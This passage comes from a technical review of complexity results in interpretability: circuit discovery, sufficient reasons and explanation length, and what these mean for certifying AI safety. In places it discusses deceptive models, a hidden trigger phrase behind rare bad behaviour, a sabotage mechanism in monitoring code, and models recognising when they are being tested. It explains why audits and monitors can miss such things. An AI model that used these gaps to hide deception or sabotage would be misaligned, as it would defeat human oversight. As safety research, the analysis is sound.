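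This becomes a question about circuits if the four guests are inner neurons and a single added input switches them all on. The network now has ten neurons: the input, four guests, four pairs and the output. The question is whether it has a circuit of at most eight neurons that gives the right output. Removing Dev and the pair Cara–Dev leaves one. In general, such a circuit exists exactly when three guests all know one another. The circuit is also globally faithful, because the only other input is 0, for which both it and the full network output 0.

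### Circuits for one input and for every input

The party puzzle shows that finding a small, globally faithful circuit is at least NP-hard. Adolfi and colleagues used a different puzzle to place the problem on the second level. Given a list of rules that together cover every possible case, the puzzle is to decide whether some k of them are enough to cover every case. In logical terms, the list is a formula that is always true. Each rule is a term that joins three variables or their negations with AND, and the terms are joined with OR.

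The corresponding network has a pair of neurons for each term. An extra neuron blocks the output unless the circuit keeps every neuron that represents a variable, so the only way to make the circuit smaller is to drop terms. Finding a small circuit therefore means choosing which terms to keep and then checking that they cover all 2^n combinations of values of the n variables. The choice and the check correspond to the "there exists" and "for all" that define the second level.

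Adolfi and colleagues also analysed other questions that interpretability researchers ask about neurons:

| Question | For one input or a listed few | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can clamping at most k neurons to a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
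| Can patching in at most k activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every faithful circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

Disabling one circuit may not remove a dangerous behaviour, because self-repair can undo the effect. A developer would therefore want to find neurons that all the faithful circuits share, which is why the question about overlapping every faithful circuit matters. Finding them is hard even for a single input. The last question in the table is about the same kind of redundancy.

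Most of these results concern circuits or sets of limited size. It is an open problem, even for one input, whether an efficient method can find *some* minimal circuit, however large. The theorems treat single neurons in a multilayer perceptron as the components of a circuit. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in those models. Showing that a search over attention heads or learned features is also hard would need a separate proof.

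Some interpretability researchers already accept the main result. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites it in describing circuit discovery as computationally intractable "in its naive form", then focuses on the next step, working out what a circuit computes. Certification would need that step too, and the theorems about finding circuits do not cover how hard that step is.

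### Why near misses do not solve the problem

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a minimum circuit stays hard even if a developer will accept a few unnecessary neurons. If a fast method always came within five neurons of the minimum, we could run it on six copies of the network, joined so that any faithful circuit must contain a working part from each copy. The result would have at most five unnecessary neurons in total, so the part from at least one copy would have none. That part would be an exact minimum circuit, which no fast method is supposed to be able to find. The same argument works for any fixed margin.

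For proportional margins, the theorems on circuits exclude a family of fast methods that could get within any chosen percentage of the minimum, however small. They leave open whether a fast method could always stay within, say, twice the minimum. The result for sufficient reasons is stronger, because if FPT ≠ W[1], no polynomial-time method always stays within *any* constant factor of the minimum.

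Counting is also harder for networks than for simpler models. Barceló and colleagues prove that an efficient method can estimate the number of completions with output 1 to within any chosen percentage for a perceptron, but that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can do so for a ReLU network. If output 1 represents a failure, such an estimate would distinguish a network that never fails from one that fails on a single input, because an estimate accurate in percentage terms must be exactly zero when the true number is zero. It would therefore settle an absence claim, which helps explain why it is so hard to get.

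Randomness does not rescue the search for small circuits either, given some further conjectures. Adolfi and colleagues exclude three kinds of method:

- methods that are always fast and are wrong in only a small number of cases;
- methods that are always fast and are right with high probability on each case;
- methods that are always right and are fast with high probability.

It is easy to read too much into the first of these results, because it concerns the number of errors a method makes rather than their share. The theorem does not rule out a method that is wrong on only one network in a million, since there are exponentially many networks of a given size and such a method could still make an enormous number of errors.

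The premise about approximation has a larger gap, because the theorems about circuits still require exact faithfulness. Adolfi and colleagues leave approximate outputs to future work, so their results do not show that finding a short, *nearly* faithful circuit is hard. Someone defending the argument could reply that certification has to rule out even small disagreements between the circuit and the model. If a model misbehaves once in a million conversations, a circuit could match it in all the others and still miss the problem.

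Experiments give the premise some further support. Adolfi and colleagues attribute the mixed results of interpretability methods partly to accumulating errors, which may be impossible to keep small according to their theorems. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which one popular method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour when researchers paraphrased the prompts. This is worrying for anyone citing a circuit in a safety case, but hardness is not the only possible cause. In the lender's network, {a} and {b} are both faithful for the same applicant. If a model similarly contains many equally good circuits, even a perfect search could return a different one each time.

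### A limit on length instead of time

The results so far leave open that a short, faithful explanation exists but is hard to find. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that in complex settings it may not exist. They prove that when a model performs well in a complex environment, its explanation cannot be both short and completely faithful. The proof does not assume P ≠ NP, and the result would hold even with unlimited computing time.

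The theorem is about a model that gives the answer y to the prompt x with probability Q(y|x). Let e be a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x, with |e| characters, each of which takes at most L bits to store. Then

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

The first term measures performance, and is small if the model gives the right answer a high probability. On the other side, C(y|x) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of y given x, the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. The constant c does not depend on the model, the prompt or the answer.

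The inequality is easiest to understand as a fact about compression. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability the model gives each answer. They can then assign shorter codes to likelier answers, so that specifying y takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code for y together form a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). If the shortest program has 10,000 bits and the model gives the answer a probability of 2^−2000, the explanation needs about 8,000 bits, ignoring the constant, or about 1,100 characters at seven bits each.

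Complete faithfulness is a very strong requirement, because a fixed computer program must be able to recover the probability of every possible answer from the explanation, to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang do not analyse explanations that are slightly less faithful. Their theorem also can't support the second premise of the argument against certification, that an explanation has to be short to be interpretable, because they assume that premise. Nobody can compute in practice how complex a real environment is. Because programs could not produce good text until large language models arrived, Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that conversation is complex enough for the theorem to matter.

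When the output is only the model's answer, the theorem also can't require an explanation much longer than that answer. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the answer's length, which might be 3,000 characters. Suzuki and Wang extend the result to global explanations, which must be at least as long as the explanation for any one prompt, give or take a constant. But this lower limit grows with the length of the answers, not with the size of the model. The limit can be much larger if the explanation also has to account for the model's internal values, which the theorem allows as part of the output.

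Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. Their conclusion counts against a certificate based on a complete account of the model, but still allows one based on narrower claims.

### Size and rare cases

An informal argument supports the premise that explanations must be short. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, contrasts the terabytes of weights in an advanced model with the paragraph, less than a kilobyte of text, that a person can keep in mind. The weights are at least a billion times larger. The commentary argues that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far simpler model.

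This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will summarise a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker reason to doubt that particular properties have short explanations. For example, "this program never connects to the internet" can be true of a program with millions of lines, and knowing it would not help anyone rewrite the program in one sentence. The premise also assumes that a person must read the explanation, but a computer might be able to check a very long one.

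Rare cases best support the premise that certification needs explanations that remain faithful beyond the tested inputs. An AI Frontiers commentary argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. A short explanation keeps the general pattern but omits the exceptions, where the risks often are. The commentary describes a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components explained the model's behaviour less well.

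None of this is a theorem, and it doesn't count against every use of internals. AI Frontiers itself favours representation engineering, which looks for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. The experiment that reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested used much the same method. The premise is also much more plausible for claims that a model lacks something than for claims to have detected something, which don't need an explanation that covers every exception.

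A broader argument appeals to *computational irreducibility*. The only way to learn what an irreducible system will do is to let it run, whereas astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without simulating every moment in between. Ecosystems often seem to be irreducible, and advanced AI agents interacting with the world might be too. If so, nobody could reliably predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment by studying its internals. Broad predictions might still be possible, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule, but they would leave out most of the detail.

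Nobody has proved that AI agents are irreducible in this sense. Even if they are, a safety claim may need only a broad prediction, such as that an agent without network access can't copy its weights to an outside server. The argument would also be a problem for behavioural testing, because a test shows what an agent does in the test environment, and a developer has to certify it for environments where it hasn't yet run.

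## The case that hardness leaves room for useful assurance

Adolfi and colleagues, who proved most of the results about circuits, write that their findings "should not paralyze efforts to interpret neural network models", and they list ways forward. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind and researchers who work with verifiers also see reasons to continue. Their arguments challenge different premises. One argument is that safety work may not need the shortest explanation, or even a complete one. Another is that a problem with no efficient general method can still be solvable in most cases that arise in practice. A third is that a developer who can't answer one question about a model can ask an easier one, or build a model that is easier to analyze.

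### Doing without the shortest explanation

The first argument, made by the Google DeepMind team, is based on experience. The team's main example is the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded even though the researchers had only a rough idea of how the model recognised tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* attributes the field's successes to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". Theorems about minimum circuits don't apply to this work because nobody involved was looking for a minimum circuit.

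Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, also questions what we should expect from assurance. He doubts that either examining internals or testing behaviour will give high reliability against a superintelligent system, such as might be meant by a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He would instead combine many imperfect safeguards, and he values methods that use internals because their errors may be less correlated with those of other methods. A monitor that catches half of the cases every other safeguard misses will halve the remaining risk, even if nobody can explain how the network works.

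This reply depends on weaker certificates. A regulator who wanted a guarantee that a model has no hidden goals would get a probability instead.

### Hard problems that solvers handle every day

Satisfiability, of which 3-SAT is one form, is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it. Chip makers use SAT solvers to check that a design matches its specification, and software engineers use them to look for inputs that would crash a program. A solver picks a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It then adds a clause that rules out the combination responsible, so it doesn't try that combination again. On formulas from industry, which tend to have much regular structure, solvers often finish quickly even with millions of variables.

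Adolfi and colleagues point out that some searches for circuits could use these solvers. Finding a small circuit that is faithful on one given input is NP-complete, so it translates efficiently into satisfiability. One variable per neuron can record whether the circuit keeps that neuron, and clauses can encode the network's arithmetic, limit the circuit's size and require the right output. Any assignment that satisfies the formula then describes such a circuit. The same method works for finding a few neurons to disable, clamp or patch on a given input. It does not work for finding small circuits that must be faithful on every input, because that problem is on the second level, and an efficient translation would exist only if the second level were no harder than NP.

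Hadad and colleagues use solvers for a different NP-complete problem, minimum hitting set, where the task is to find the smallest set that shares a member with every set in a given collection. They first look for groups of components whose removal breaks the model's behaviour. In the lender's network at input (1,1,1), removing a or b alone leaves the approval in place, but removing both does not, so {a, b} is such a group. Every faithful circuit must keep at least one member of every group. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest set that does so is a minimum circuit, in this case {a} or {b}.

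An incomplete list of groups is useful too, because it sets a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In experiments on image classifiers, Hadad and colleagues listed only groups of up to three components. Some of the circuits they had found by simpler methods matched the resulting limit in size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists in those cases.

However, the evidence that SAT solvers work well comes from chip design and software, and researchers have built quite small formulas that defeat them. Experiments have to show whether a search inside a neural network is more like a chip-design problem or more like one of those formulas, and the answer depends on the size of the network. Adolfi and colleagues add that people often underestimate the theoretical limits on how well any shortcut can perform on an intractable problem.

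### Asking an easier question

Adolfi and colleagues suggest several ways forward, including looking for quantities that stay small in practice, tolerating small errors in the output, and describing networks at a more abstract level than single neurons. Developers could also choose or train models that are easier to explain. The paper gives efficient methods for several easier questions as well.

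One such question is which neurons respond to a concept. Given some inputs that contain the concept and some that don't, the task is to find the neurons that exceed a chosen activation on every input with the concept and stay below it on every input without. With a thousand inputs of each kind, this takes 2,000 runs of the model and a comparison of the recorded activations. Each neuron passes or fails by itself, so there is no need to search over sets of neurons.

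Another asks for a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a faithful circuit together with one component, the *breaking point*, whose removal makes it unfaithful. The method finds one for a given input as follows:

1. Put the network's n neurons in any order.
2. Define a series of nested circuits. C₀ is the whole network, C₁ leaves out the first neuron, C₂ leaves out the first two, and so on until Cₙ, which is empty. C₀ is faithful by definition, and the method takes for granted that Cₙ is not.
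3. Test the circuit halfway along. If it is faithful, continue with the later half of the series, and otherwise with the earlier half.
4. Stop when a faithful circuit stands next to an unfaithful one. The faithful one is the answer, and the single neuron by which they differ is the breaking point.

Each test runs a circuit once on the input and halves the part of the series left to search. A network with a million neurons therefore needs about 20 tests, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The researcher chooses the order of the neurons and can steer the search towards a smaller circuit by putting those that look unimportant first.

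The series must contain a breaking point, because it starts with a faithful circuit and ends with an unfaithful one. But circuits can become unfaithful and then faithful again along the way, and the search finds only one of these changes. It therefore does not show how many of the remaining neurons the circuit needs, or whether a much smaller circuit exists.

### Four strengths of minimality

In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, for example, components v1 to v6 compute x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0, and the network combines them with ⊕ to output x2. Suppose a circuit is faithful if it matches the network on all four possible inputs. If we remove the components one at a time from v6 to v1, the seven circuits, starting with the full network, are faithful, faithful, unfaithful, faithful, unfaithful, faithful and unfaithful.

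The search first tests the middle circuit, {v1, v2, v3}, which is faithful. It then tests {v1, v2}, which is not, and stops. It returns {v1, v2, v3}, with v3 as the breaking point. The smaller circuit {v1} is also faithful and is in the series, but the search never tests it.

If we start from v1 instead, the result is worse. Both {v4, v5, v6} and {v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} always output 0, so both tests fail and the search returns the entire network. This answer is correct, since removing v1 does break the network, but it includes all six components and we learn about only one of them.

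The same network has examples of all four strengths of minimality:

| Strength | What breaks the circuit | Example | Faithfulness tests for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one particular component | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5, v6} | About log₂ n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component | {v1, v2, v3} | At most about n²/2 |
| Minimal | Removing any component or group | {v2, v4} | No efficient general method known |
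| Minimum | Same as minimal, and no faithful circuit is smaller | {v1} | No efficient general method unless P = NP |

The whole network is not locally minimal because v6 always outputs 0 and can be removed. Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of its five components breaks it.

Local minimality takes far more work than quasi-minimality. The method goes through the components repeatedly, removing whatever it can, until a full pass changes nothing. For a million neurons, that could take 500 billion tests, compared with 20 for quasi-minimality. Even then the circuit may be much too large. Hadad and colleagues describe a network in which one neuron computes x, the correct output, and the others come in pairs that add and subtract the same amount. With 500 such pairs, removing any single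 neuron changes the output, so the full network of 1,001 inner neurons is locally minimal, even though the neuron that computes x would be enough on its own.

Whether a circuit counts as minimal can also depend on how finely a researcher divides the network. Niels and Iván found cases in which splitting the network into smaller components made a non-minimal circuit minimal, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

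A stricter standard of faithfulness can make a minimal circuit easier to find. Suppose the circuit must stay faithful whatever values the components outside it take, over a range that includes every combination of the values they have on the inputs in question. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding a component to a faithful circuit then never makes it unfaithful. A single pass that tests the removal of each component once is therefore enough to reach a minimal circuit. But each of these tests covers a whole range of values and needs a verifier, whereas each test in the binary search only had to run a circuit once.

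### Why common methods appear to work

Researchers keep publishing plausible minimal circuits, which is puzzling if such circuits are so hard to find. A well-known automated method, introduced by Conmy and colleagues in 2023, goes through a network's components and removes each one that has little effect on the behaviour. The method is fast, so it is unlikely to solve the problems in the hardness theorems. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it gives interesting results because it is well suited to an easier problem, finding quasi-minimal circuits.

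When a search of this kind first keeps a component, its current circuit is faithful by the chosen test, and removing that component would make it unfaithful. The circuit is therefore quasi-minimal. If a researcher checks that the circuit reproduces the behaviour and that removing a key part destroys that behaviour, both checks will succeed. Neither would reveal superfluous components or failures on other inputs.

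According to Adolfi and colleagues, this also explains the method's known weaknesses. Its circuits often fail outside the tested inputs, contain unnecessary parts, and vary greatly with the task and settings. The toy network showed how much the order of removal alone can affect the result.

Tests of published circuits fit this explanation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran Velez et al., 2024) examined whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour was confined to the circuit and whether the circuit was minimal. Circuits deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, while those discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. Hardness may explain the shortfall, but a trained transformer may also have no small, self-contained circuit for some tasks, in which case even a perfect search would not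 find one.

### What the weaker explanation can support

The value of a quasi-minimal circuit for safety depends on which of the four uses of internal evidence a developer has in mind.

A circuit with a known breaking point is good enough for finding a specific defect, even if it includes unnecessary components. An auditor can use the circuit and its breaking point as clues to where to look and what to change. Once the auditor has inputs that make the model misbehave, the unnecessary components no longer matter.

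Monitoring needs only a signal, not a circuit, and it is computationally easy both to find neurons that respond to a concept and to train a probe. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. Measuring their error rates is still a problem, but the difficulty is with data rather than with searching through circuits.

Explaining a known behaviour is less straightforward, because a breaking point of the circuit need not be a breaking point of the model. For the applicant with all three features, removing a from the circuit {a} ends the approval, but removing a from the lender's full network does not, because b takes over. Adolfi and colleagues have a version of the search that tests neurons inside the full network. It uses one input on which the model makes a bad choice and several on which it makes a good one. The search finds a set of neurons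 whose activations, copied from the bad case into the good ones, always produce the bad choice. It also finds one neuron in the set without which the copying fails in at least one case. Binary search works here too, because copying every activation reproduces the bad choice and copying none does not.

The search identifies neurons that can cause the behaviour, but it may not distinguish between rival explanations. If a model puts a vulnerability into monitoring code, the set could include some neurons involved in confusion and others involved in sabotage, and the search has shown only one neuron in the set to be essential. Superfluous neurons also allow more interpretations of a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which studies small networks trained to compute logic gates, notes that the number of potential interpretations grows exponentially with the circuit's size. If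 each of 20 unnecessary neurons had two plausible interpretations, they would multiply the total number by about a million.

Absence claims are the least well supported, and critics of certification can reply that these are the claims that matter. A part that is unnecessary on the tested inputs may determine the output on others. In the lender's network, b seems unnecessary for the applicant who has everything, but it alone secures approval for an applicant without property. If b were a mechanism for sabotage, an explanation that left it out as unnecessary would omit the dangerous part. Even a *minimum* circuit for the first applicant would leave b out, so the problem comes from the inputs the explanation doesn't cover as well as from the weaker form of minimality.

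Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, measured a gap of this kind for input features, using a handwritten-digit classifier whose input images had 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 test inputs, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction, but over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, 15 were needed. Four of the five blocks that had looked removable were therefore necessary, and Simas could prove this for each one with a pair of inputs.

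Circuits can also fail very close to ordinary inputs, so it isn't enough to answer that most of those combinations look nothing like digits. When Hadad and colleagues built circuits for image classifiers by testing them on samples, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful throughout a small region around the images. Circuits built with a verifier always stayed faithful in that region and were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons on average instead of 13 for handwritten digits.

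Simas's example also supports the argument for changing the model. The digit classifier was a decision tree, so the audit could compare the tree's leaves with one another instead of trying 4.3 billion inputs. Frontier models lack such a convenient structure, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

Nanda concedes to critics that researchers can't easily show they haven't missed a mechanism for deception, whether they understand 90 percent of a model or 99.99 percent. A reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and switch off the rest, so nobody would have to prove the rest was harmless. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for more like 20 to 50 percent of the tiny parts of models they address. A quasi-minimal circuit would also be a poor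 candidate for this plan, because its superfluous neurons would keep running.

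## Explaining one decision or all behaviour: which one a safety claim needs

An explanation that is right about one applicant can be wrong about the next, so a developer has to know which inputs a safety claim covers before choosing an explanation to support it. The difference lies in the claim's quantifier, the part that tells us whether it is about one input, every input or most inputs. Suppose a test D returns 1 if the model's behaviour on input x is deceptive and 0 if it isn't. Three similar-sounding claims then turn out to be quite different:

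| Claim | In symbols | Matching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| This action was not deceptive | D(x) = 0 for one given x | Local |
| The model never deceives | D(x) = 0 for every x | Global |
| The model rarely deceives in deployment | D(x) = 1 with probability at most ε, for x drawn from deployment | Distributional (true of a stated share of inputs) |

Someone investigating an incident needs a claim about one action. Someone who claims that a model is free of deception must show that it never acts deceptively, and a single deceptive action would refute that. A developer who only wants to show that the risk is low may be content to show that the model rarely acts deceptively, which one such action would hardly affect.

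A claim about every input can be easier to settle than a question about a single decision. If D is quick to compute, "the model never deceives" is a coNP problem, because one bad input refutes it. Finding a minimum sufficient reason for a single decision is harder, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. This is possible because a local sufficient reason starts from one input's values but covers many inputs. For example, the reason {x1} for our loan applicant guarantees approval for all four kinds of applicant who own property.

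### The shortest reason for one decision and for all of them

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare the two kinds of explanation for the three kinds of model that Barceló and colleagues studied. They define a *global sufficient reason* as a set S of features that determines the output whatever values those features take, so that f(x) = f(y) for any two inputs x and y that agree on S.

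The lender's model has only one such set, {x1, x2, x3}, although any single decision can be explained with at most two features. If the application form also asked for a favourite colour, x4, and the model ignored it, the same three features would still be globally sufficient and x4 would be redundant.

Every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which is the set of all features that can change the output on their own for at least one input. A global sufficient reason must contain every such feature, because if it left one out, two inputs could agree on the whole set and still get different outputs. It needs no other features, because if two inputs agree on these, one can be turned into the other by changing the remaining features one at a time, and no step changes the output.

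A minimal sufficient reason for a single decision need not be unique. If 21 people vote by majority and all of them vote yes, any 11 of those votes form a minimal sufficient reason for the result, so there are 352,716 minimal reasons.

Because the minimal global sufficient reason is unique, there is no need to search over sets of features. Refuting the claim that some global sufficient reason has at most k features takes only k + 1 features and, for each, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different outputs. These pairs are a short proof that the claim is false, so the problem is in coNP. A verifier can find the whole minimal set with one query per feature, whereas finding the minimum reason for one decision may take exponentially many queries.

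In this table, the class before each arrow is for one decision and the class after it is for all inputs:

| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | P → P | P → coNP-complete | coNP-complete → coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete → P | P → coNP-complete | Second level → coNP-complete |
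| Is this feature redundant (in no minimal reason)? | coNP-complete → P | coNP-complete → coNP-complete | Second level → coNP-complete |
| Is this feature necessary (in every reason)? | P → P | P → P | P → coNP-complete |
| What share of completions keeps the output? | P → P | #P-complete → #P-complete | #P-complete → #P-complete |

The shortest sufficient reason is harder to find globally than locally for a perceptron, but easier for a neural network or decision diagram. Global questions about networks aren't always easier, though. Checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is equally hard locally and globally, and checking whether a feature is necessary is harder globally. We can check necessity for one decision by changing the feature and running the network again, but to show that the feature is necessary for every decision, we have to show that changing it flips the output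 on every input.

A perceptron that awards points to applicants shows why global questions can be hard even for a linear model. Suppose it approves whenever

3·x1 + 5·x2 + 9·x3 + x4 ≥ 12.

x4 can change the decision for an applicant only if the other features add up to exactly 11. Their possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, so x4 is redundant. If the threshold rises to 13, x4 matters, because 3 + 9 = 12. With many features, this becomes the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total, which is NP-complete. For a single applicant, we know the values and can just rank their contributions.

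Global redundancy is a kind of absence claim. It is useful for a lender because, if gender is redundant, the model doesn't use it in deciding any application. The claim is less useful for a language model whose features are the words at each position in a prompt. Almost every position affects the output for some prompt, so the minimal global reason would probably be the entire prompt.

### Why circuits go the other way

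A small circuit that is faithful on every input is harder to find than one that is faithful on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the single-input problem is NP-complete and the every-input problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run, whereas checking a sufficient reason for even one decision means considering every possible value of the other features. Global sufficient reasons are easier to find because there is only one minimal one, but a network can have several minimal circuits. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, {v1} and {v2, v4} are both minimal circuits that match the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture a similar gap between the local and global versions of their other questions about circuits, such as which neurons to disable or patch.

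A claim can also cover a small region of inputs, which is more than one input but fewer than all of them. To check that a circuit is faithful to the network over such a region, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to check whether their outputs ever differ by more than the tolerance. For handwritten digits, finding a circuit this way took about ten minutes on average, compared with a third of a second for testing on samples. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it took about 50 minutes.

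Whether a circuit passes also depends on the patch, meaning the values assigned to the components outside the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore tested circuits against every combination of outside values that inputs from a region could produce. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found with zero or average patches passed, depending on the dataset and patch.

### Claims about most inputs

Strict sufficiency is often too demanding, since one odd completion out of billions is enough to break it. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, allow exceptions by giving each set of features a score, which they call a *value function*. For one input x, the score of a set S is

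v(S) = Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ),

where z is a random input. The global score is the average of v(S) over random inputs x. It is the probability that two inputs get the same output if we draw the first at random and the second from those that agree with it on S. A set is δ-sufficient if its score is at least δ, and with δ = 1 we are back to strict sufficiency, at least for inputs that can occur.

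These are some scores for the lender's model if each feature is a fair coin flip. The local scores are for an applicant with an income and a guarantor but no property, (0,1,1).

| Features held fixed | Local score | Global score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| {x1} | 0.25 | 0.813 |
| {x2} | 0.75 | 0.563 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| {x2, x3} | 1 | 0.625 |
| {x1, x2, x3} | 1 | 1 |

A value function is **monotone** if adding a feature never lowers the score. The local score isn't monotone. This applicant gets approval despite having no property, so fixing x1 = 0 makes approval less likely and lowers the score from 0.625 to 0.25. The global score is monotone for every model and every distribution of inputs. Adding a yes-or-no feature splits each group of inputs in two, and raises that group's score by

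2 · P₁ · P₀ · (g₁ − g₀)²,

where P₁ and P₀ are the shares of the group with and without the feature, and g₁ and g₀ are their approval rates. A square can't be negative. For x1, the gain is 2 · ½ · ½ · (1 − ¼)² ≈ 0.281, which takes the global score from 0.531 to 0.813.

Global δ-sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that a sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, just as some circuits stay faithful when components are added. Pruning features one by one therefore always reaches a minimal global δ-sufficient reason. For a single decision, this pruning can fail, and finding a minimal *local* δ-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees.

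If we allow exceptions, the minimal global reason is no longer always unique. At δ = 0.85, {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are both minimal global reasons for the lender's model, and some other models have exponentially many.

The other two properties describe how much each new feature adds. A value function is **supermodular** if a new feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets, and **submodular** if it adds at most as much. In the table, x2 raises the global score by about 0.03 when nothing else is fixed and by about 0.06 when x1 is already fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that, when the features are statistically independent, the global score for sufficient reasons is supermodular and the matching score for contrastive reasons is submodular.

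Submodularity helps a greedy method that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. For global contrastive reasons, the method finds a reason that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The guarantee for sufficient reasons is weaker and also depends on how steeply the gains increase.

The efficient methods for networks assume that random inputs are drawn from a finite dataset. To find a minimal global reason, the method runs the model once on each input and then compares pairs of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, it needs 10,000 runs, plus about 50 million comparisons for each set of features it scores. This works for any model that is quick to run, and it doesn't require independent features.

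The guarantees about size require the features to be independent, which is hard to meet with a finite dataset. If 40 yes-or-no features are independent and each takes both values, all 2^40 combinations must have some chance of occurring, so the dataset would need more than a trillion inputs. Without independence, the score may not be supermodular. In one of the paper's examples, the model copies x1, and x2 is correlated with x1. Fixing x2 first raises the score by 0.08, but fixing it after x1 adds nothing.

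Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee finding a local reason within any fixed factor of the minimum size, even if the dataset has only one input. This result isn't quite comparable with the one for global reasons, because the two consider different inputs. The local proof fills in the free features from a baseline input, which creates mixed inputs that need not be in the dataset, while the method for minimal global reasons only compares complete inputs from the dataset. Some of the apparent advantage of global explanations may therefore come from evaluating the model on fewer inputs.

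### Important features and absent dangers

A minimal global reason identifies features that largely determine the output, but it doesn't show whether the output is safe. If we reversed every decision the lender's model makes, all the global scores would stay the same. Similarly, a model that refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones has the same scores as a model that does the reverse.

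An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model behaves badly on one input in a million, whenever a secret trigger phrase appears. With no features fixed, the probability that two random inputs get the same verdict is

0.999999² + 0.000001² ≈ 0.999998.

The empty set therefore passes even a threshold of δ = 0.9999. The explanation would satisfy its definition but leave out the feature an auditor most needs to know about.

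Setting δ = 1 would catch the trigger only if the dataset contained it. Otherwise, the method would never run the model on an input that reveals the bad behaviour. A claim that the bad behaviour is absent must cover every input the model could receive, and that brings back the coNP-complete problems that the finite dataset avoided.

### Explanations restricted to realistic inputs

It may seem unreasonable to make an explanation account for the many possible inputs that will never occur. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. Some of the pixels might settle the answer for every image of a digit, yet fail to be a sufficient reason because filling in the other pixels with parts of a cat changes the output.

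They add a second model, a detector π, which outputs 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for the rest. A set S is then a sufficient reason for x if f(y) = f(x) for every input y that agrees with x on S and has π(y) = 1. This can make reasons shorter. Suppose everyone with a guarantor has an income. For the applicant with all three features, {x3} is then a sufficient reason, because every realistic applicant with a guarantor also has an income and gets approved. Without the restriction to realistic inputs, {x3} isn't sufficient, because the model refuses (0,0,1).

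The restriction can also make explanations harder to find. If the detector is a neural network, these problems change class even when the model itself is a decision diagram:

- Finding the fewest changes that flip the output goes from P to NP-complete.
- Finding the shortest sufficient reason goes from NP-complete to the second level.
- Counting the completions that change the output goes from P to #P-complete.

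The proof uses a trivial model that outputs 1 on x and 0 on everything else. Any change to x flips the output, so it only remains to determine which changed inputs the detector accepts. Explaining the trivial model therefore amounts to explaining the detector.

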